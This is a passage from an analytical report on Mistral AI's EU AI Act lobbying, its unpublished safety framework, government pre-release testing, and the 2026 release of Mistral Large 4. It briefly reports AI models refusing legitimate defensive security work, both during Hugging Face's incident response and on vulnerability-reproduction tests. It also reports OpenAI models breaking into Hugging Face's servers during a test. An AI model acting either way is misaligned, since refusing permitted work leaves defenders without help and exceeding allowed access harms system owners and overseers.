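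Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the Act, told reporters that the story about European champions "seems to have been a front for American-influenced big tech lobby". In the same RTÉ report, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the lobbying "legitimate but strong" and said the deal showed Parliament had been right to hold firm on the most powerful models. Green members asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft.

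A French official denied that the government had known about the deal. Mistral's reply seems to have been brief, since MSPoweruser's *Microsoft's partnership with Mistral raises lobbying concerns in the EU* mentions only that Mistral stressed its commitment to independence.

The timing supports part of the charge. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, later said the talks had taken "some months of work", so Mistral was negotiating with Microsoft while lobbying on the Act, according to *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024). Lawmakers asked to protect a European company would have wanted to know that. But the overlap does not show that Mistral was acting for Microsoft, and the companies' positions suggest that it was not. In a paper of 13 October 2023, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Microsoft accepted rules for "the most capable category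 of models" and asked the EU to leave out the rest. Mensch wanted no rules for models at all. Mistral had also been making its case since June, for its own commercial reasons.

### Mistral's position in 2025 and 2026

Mensch's tone has softened since the deal, but his objection is the same. In March 2025 he thought the Act had been premature and too focused on technology, though it was "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*). Four months later Mistral joined other European companies in asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The request covered high-risk uses of AI as well as general-purpose models, which is difficult to reconcile with Mensch's 2023 argument that regulating uses was the right approach. O, who no longer speaks for the company, told the inquiry in 2026 that he regretted the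 delay to the high-risk rules, especially where children are concerned.

Mensch gave evidence to the same inquiry the day before O did, as recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). His main complaint was now that the AI Act overlaps with EU law on personal data and copyright but doesn't quite match it, and that 27 national authorities enforce the rules with varying strictness. Mistral had five of its roughly 1,000 employees working on compliance, which he found tiresome but feasible. He worried that the rules might drive future founders to the United States. Mistral AI's policy paper makes the same complaint about overlapping rules. Mensch also told the deputies that new rules always favour whoever has the most lobbyists in Brussels, and that the Americans win for that reason, though Mistral's own lobbying had gone rather well in 2023, when it had 22 employees.

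### Whether the campaign contradicted the statement

Mistral could take part in the Bletchley statement and oppose the EU's rules without contradicting itself, because the statement calls for developers to test their models but leaves legislation to governments. A company can think it should test its models, and even let a government test them, while believing that a legal duty would be rigid, expensive and soon out of date. France, Germany and Italy took a similar position when they proposed a code of conduct two weeks after the summit.

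Mensch's reasons for opposing the rules are hard to reconcile with the statement. He argued that a model without a use should not be regulated, because the risk comes from what people do with it. An objection only that legislation was too slow or too costly would have fitted the statement easily. The premise of the Bletchley session was that a model can have harmful capabilities of its own, which someone should look for before anybody builds on it. If Mensch was right, it is hard to see the purpose of such a test. In May 2024 he went further, telling TIME, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models". A developer who is sure of that has little reason to delay a release while a government examines the weights.

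The two positions also differ on the role of governments. The statement left each government to arrange outside evaluation under its own laws. France had no law for this, and the tiered approach was the most likely to provide one. Under the joint paper, developers would have described their own models, and the published accounts of the paper mention no outside tests. If Mensch had won the argument completely, a French or European official could still have asked Mistral for a model before release, but Mistral could have refused without legal penalty.

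The June letter is closer to the Bletchley statement than anything Mensch said in November. By signing it, he endorsed the view that safety testing before release "must be enforced" by a body of experts acting under broad legal principles. That is stronger than the statement, which contains no means of enforcement. Mistral could have returned to that proposal after the summit and asked for a light law backed by a competent testing body, but two weeks after Bletchley, Mensch was arguing that the models did not require any change to the law.

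## What is known of testing and safety documents at Mistral since 2023

As of October 2026, public accounts of the government testing that followed the Bletchley summit hardly mention Mistral. In May 2024 the company agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but it does not appear to have done so.

### Government tests

The British institute started slowly. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the companies in the Bletchley agreement had not given the institute access to their models before release. The article set off the dispute over what those companies had agreed to. The institute described the situation more favourably, as "real engagement", and had tested 16 models by the end of its first year.

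That total does not show which companies made the models or how many of the tests took place before release. In May 2024 the Institute published results for five language models, identified only by colour. Later that year, it and its American counterpart published results from their pre-release tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Neither the British institute nor INESIA, the AI evaluation and security body that France set up in January 2025, seems to have published comparable results for a Mistral model.

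The lack of a published result is weak evidence that no test took place. Governments can keep results private, and they can download an open-weight model and test it without telling Mistral, so a test after release may leave no public record. For a test before release, Mistral would have had to provide the model, and it would have had some reason to mention a good result, as Anthropic and OpenAI often do in the documents they publish with new models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records no public mention of external pre-release testing for Mistral Large 3, the company's flagship model of December 2025. Probably no government tested that model before release, but this is inferred from the lack of any public mention.

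In *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, rated an older model, a 2024 version of Mistral Large, "Very Good" overall on its French-language safety test. The rating is for the model combined with a filter on its answers, and someone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out.

### The framework promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, Mistral and 15 other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit that followed Bletchley. The companies committed to specific actions, whereas the Bletchley statement had recorded what participants "recognised" and "acknowledged". According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it measured the risks of its frontier models, which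 severe risks it would consider intolerable, and how it would prevent its models from posing them. If a company could not keep the risks below its own thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Companies were to take advice on the thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, which for Mistral meant France. They were also to publish the frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, which took place in Paris, Mistral's home city. (Thirteen of the 16 companies supplied a supporting statement for the press release. Mistral, Naver and Samsung did not.)

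METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, keeps a public list of the frameworks. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed Mistral among the companies that had agreed to the commitments but had not published a framework. Of the original 16, ten had published one, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other four were Mistral, Inflection, the Chinese company Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Mistral does not seem to have published a framework since, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to do so.

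Cohere, Naver and G42 all published frameworks, though none of them was obviously nearer the frontier than Mistral. METR offers a draft framework for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. Mistral could argue that the commitments refer to frontier models and that it had none. Whatever its force in early 2025, that argument is weaker now that Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, describes its newest model as "at the frontier of open weight models", according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

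So Mistral missed a deadline it had publicly accepted. This failure is better documented than anything critics have inferred from Bletchley, although the commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty.

Mistral has published narrow commitments, such as the principles in its *Child abuse prevention*, but apparently no general account of what test result would make it hold a model back. It is unclear how much the public lost as a result, because the frameworks that other companies published are not very good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of them against established practice in risk management. A company that copied the best feature of every rival's framework would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Many of the commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. Still, outsiders can quote even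 a vague framework when a company releases a risky model.

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act offered another route to a safety framework. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Mistral signed in July 2025, the same month it asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years.

The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to adopt a safety framework and assess a model's risks before putting it on the European market. They must report serious incidents to regulators, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected, and keep their safety records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when this helps to reduce risks. The Commission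 could therefore have read a company's full framework without the public having seen it.

This chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. artificialintelligenceact.eu lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples from 2025. A model qualifies by default if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Mistral's legal pages class Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model" and do not mention systemic risk. If that classification is correct, Mistral's signature did not oblige it to write a safety framework for Large 3.

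Outsiders cannot easily check the classification. A common estimate of training computation multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses at each step and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. Large 3 has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for any one token. It would have crossed the threshold at about 41 trillion tokens:

6 × (41 × 10^9) × (41 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25

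Mistral announced that it had trained Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, but did not say how many tokens it used. The training summaries that the Act requires are too coarse to give a precise count. In the summary for its smaller Ministral 3, dated 3 August 2026 in the title, Mistral (2026) ticked "more than 10 trillion" tokens of text, the highest option on the form. Mistral used to disclose even less. In December 2025 the *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI companies on openness, gave Mistral zero for explaining how it acquires training data and quoted its policy of not communicating on its datasets.

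### The 2026 safety index

Mistral received its harshest public assessment in July 2026, when it came last of nine AI companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. Seven outside reviewers graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June from public documents and a survey sent to the companies. Mistral scored 0.33 on a scale that runs up to 4.3, which is an F. DeepSeek, with 0.47, and xAI, with 0.65, also failed. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. Mistral got a D- for sharing information and an F in the other five areas, including risk assessment and safety frameworks.

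Mistral was one of four companies that did not answer the survey. The survey included six questions on external safety testing before deployment, so Mistral could have reported any tests it had not made public. Not answering may have lowered its grade, and it means that an F for risk assessment partly measures what Mistral chose to disclose.

Mistral objected to the index's method, telling Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that it penalises open models because the businesses that use them decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. Mistral also saw a risk in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else", and said that open models that outsiders can examine are a check on that power.

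The objection has some basis. One indicator measures how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, and a developer can do little to protect them once it releases its weights. The reviewers were also free to weight the indicators as they saw fit. But Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release open-weight models, and all three finished above Mistral. In current harms, the area that includes the fine-tuning indicator, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C-, DeepSeek a D- and Mistral an F. A company that releases its weights can also still publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy.

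A better reason for caution is that the index comes from the Future of Life Institute. Axios noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the index's reviewers share that concern. The institute also campaigned in 2023 for the rules on foundation models that Mistral opposed. One of the index's recommendations is that Mistral "engage substantively with existential safety", because its leaders play down the risks of frontier AI. Readers who agree with those leaders will not think worse of Mistral for this, but they can still fault it for the missing framework, which it had promised.

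### Why the timing of a test matters more for open weights

In June 2026 an American export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks, which disrupted businesses that relied on them. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, uses the suspension as an argument for open weights. Once the weights are public, Stock said, "it's impossible to cut off access".

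Stock is right, and the same fact is the main reason to test an open-weight model early. Anthropic could switch off its models within days of an order. If a government discovered a week after release that an open-weight model gave real help to someone planning a biological attack, Mistral could publish a safer version but could not recall the dangerous one.

The test also has to be harder, because testers need to find out what the model can do once someone has trained it to stop refusing.

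Mistral argues that openness acts as a check because outsiders can examine a model after its release, as happened with one of its own. In 2023, Paul Röttger could publish dangerous answers from Mistral 7B without asking anyone's permission, and thousands of researchers can do the same with each new model. Open models also help defenders. In July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the platform's staff asked Anthropic's models to help with the response. Anthropic's models refused much of the work, and the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai.

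These are good reasons to let outsiders examine a model, but outside examination does not replace testing before release. In response to Röttger's findings, Mistral added a paragraph to its web page, and the model stayed in circulation. That was tolerable for a small model in 2023. Relying on outsiders to examine models after release becomes harder to justify as models become more capable, because the first people to find a dangerous ability may not be researchers.

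### Mistral Large 4

Mistral's newest model, Mistral Large 4, has a trillion parameters, and the company offers it especially for programming and cybersecurity. Mistral opened a public preview on its own servers on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. Mistral wrote that, in the weeks between, it was having "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities" attack the model to test it. These testers got a version with less moderation and stronger cyber abilities than the public preview.

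This seems to be the first time Mistral has publicly described government bodies testing a model before it released the weights. The arrangement is also close to what Matt Clifford recommended in 2023, when he told MPs that tests of open-source models should use the full model. A version with reduced moderation is a better guide to what attackers could do with the weights than the public preview would have been.

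The announcement does not name the authorities that took part, and none of their results seem to be public. It is also unclear whether a bad result could have stopped the release. Mistral had announced the month of release before the tests were over, and Franzen reported a planned date of 27 October, two days earlier than the actual date. Mistral also continued training the model for three weeks while it was being tested, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents that carry out programming tasks, rose from 28% to 41%. An authority that tested the model in the first week of October therefore tested a noticeably weaker version than the one released to the public.

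Mistral published its own safety figure with the weights of Large 4. The model refused 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, on average across prompts from three public benchmarks. That was the highest rate Mistral measured among open models, just above the 94% of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and well above DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 51%. The figure is useful to a business that runs the model as supplied, but much less informative about the risk from attackers, because they can train the refusals away. The model's underlying skills are considerable. In October Mistral advertised a score of 82% on a test in which a model reproduces a real software vulnerability, which both defenders and attackers need to do, and then patches it. Leading closed models score near zero because they refuse to try.

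Mistral seems to have released no safety framework with Mistral Large 4. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) judged that the release of the weights revealed little about the model's strengths and flaws, and reported that Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, planned to test it in depth. Mistral says it wants such outside scrutiny, but this testing would come after the weights were public.

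### What the Commission can now demand

Large 4 may also be the first Mistral flagship for which a safety framework is a legal matter. Mistral trained it for about two months on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Each can perform roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in a number format often used for training, and developers commonly achieve about a third of the maximum speed. Two months is about 5.2 million seconds, so at 35% of the maximum the total is:

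3,800 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.35 × (5.2 × 10^6) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

At 20% it would come to just under 10^25. Large 4 therefore probably crossed the threshold, but not by enough to be certain, and the later weeks of training would add to the total. If it did, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk unless Mistral persuades the Commission otherwise. Mistral would then have to assess and reduce those risks, test the model against attack and document the results. The code's safety chapter would also apply.

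Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand a developer's documents, including test results. If the documents are not enough, it can require access to the model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give European officials a legal basis for examining Mistral's models, which nobody had in November 2023.

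The Act still does not make governments test models before release. Developers assess their own models, and the Commission can ask to see the assessment but does not approve models in advance. An order to withdraw Large 4 would not affect copies people had already downloaded. There is no public sign that the Commission has used any of these powers on Mistral.
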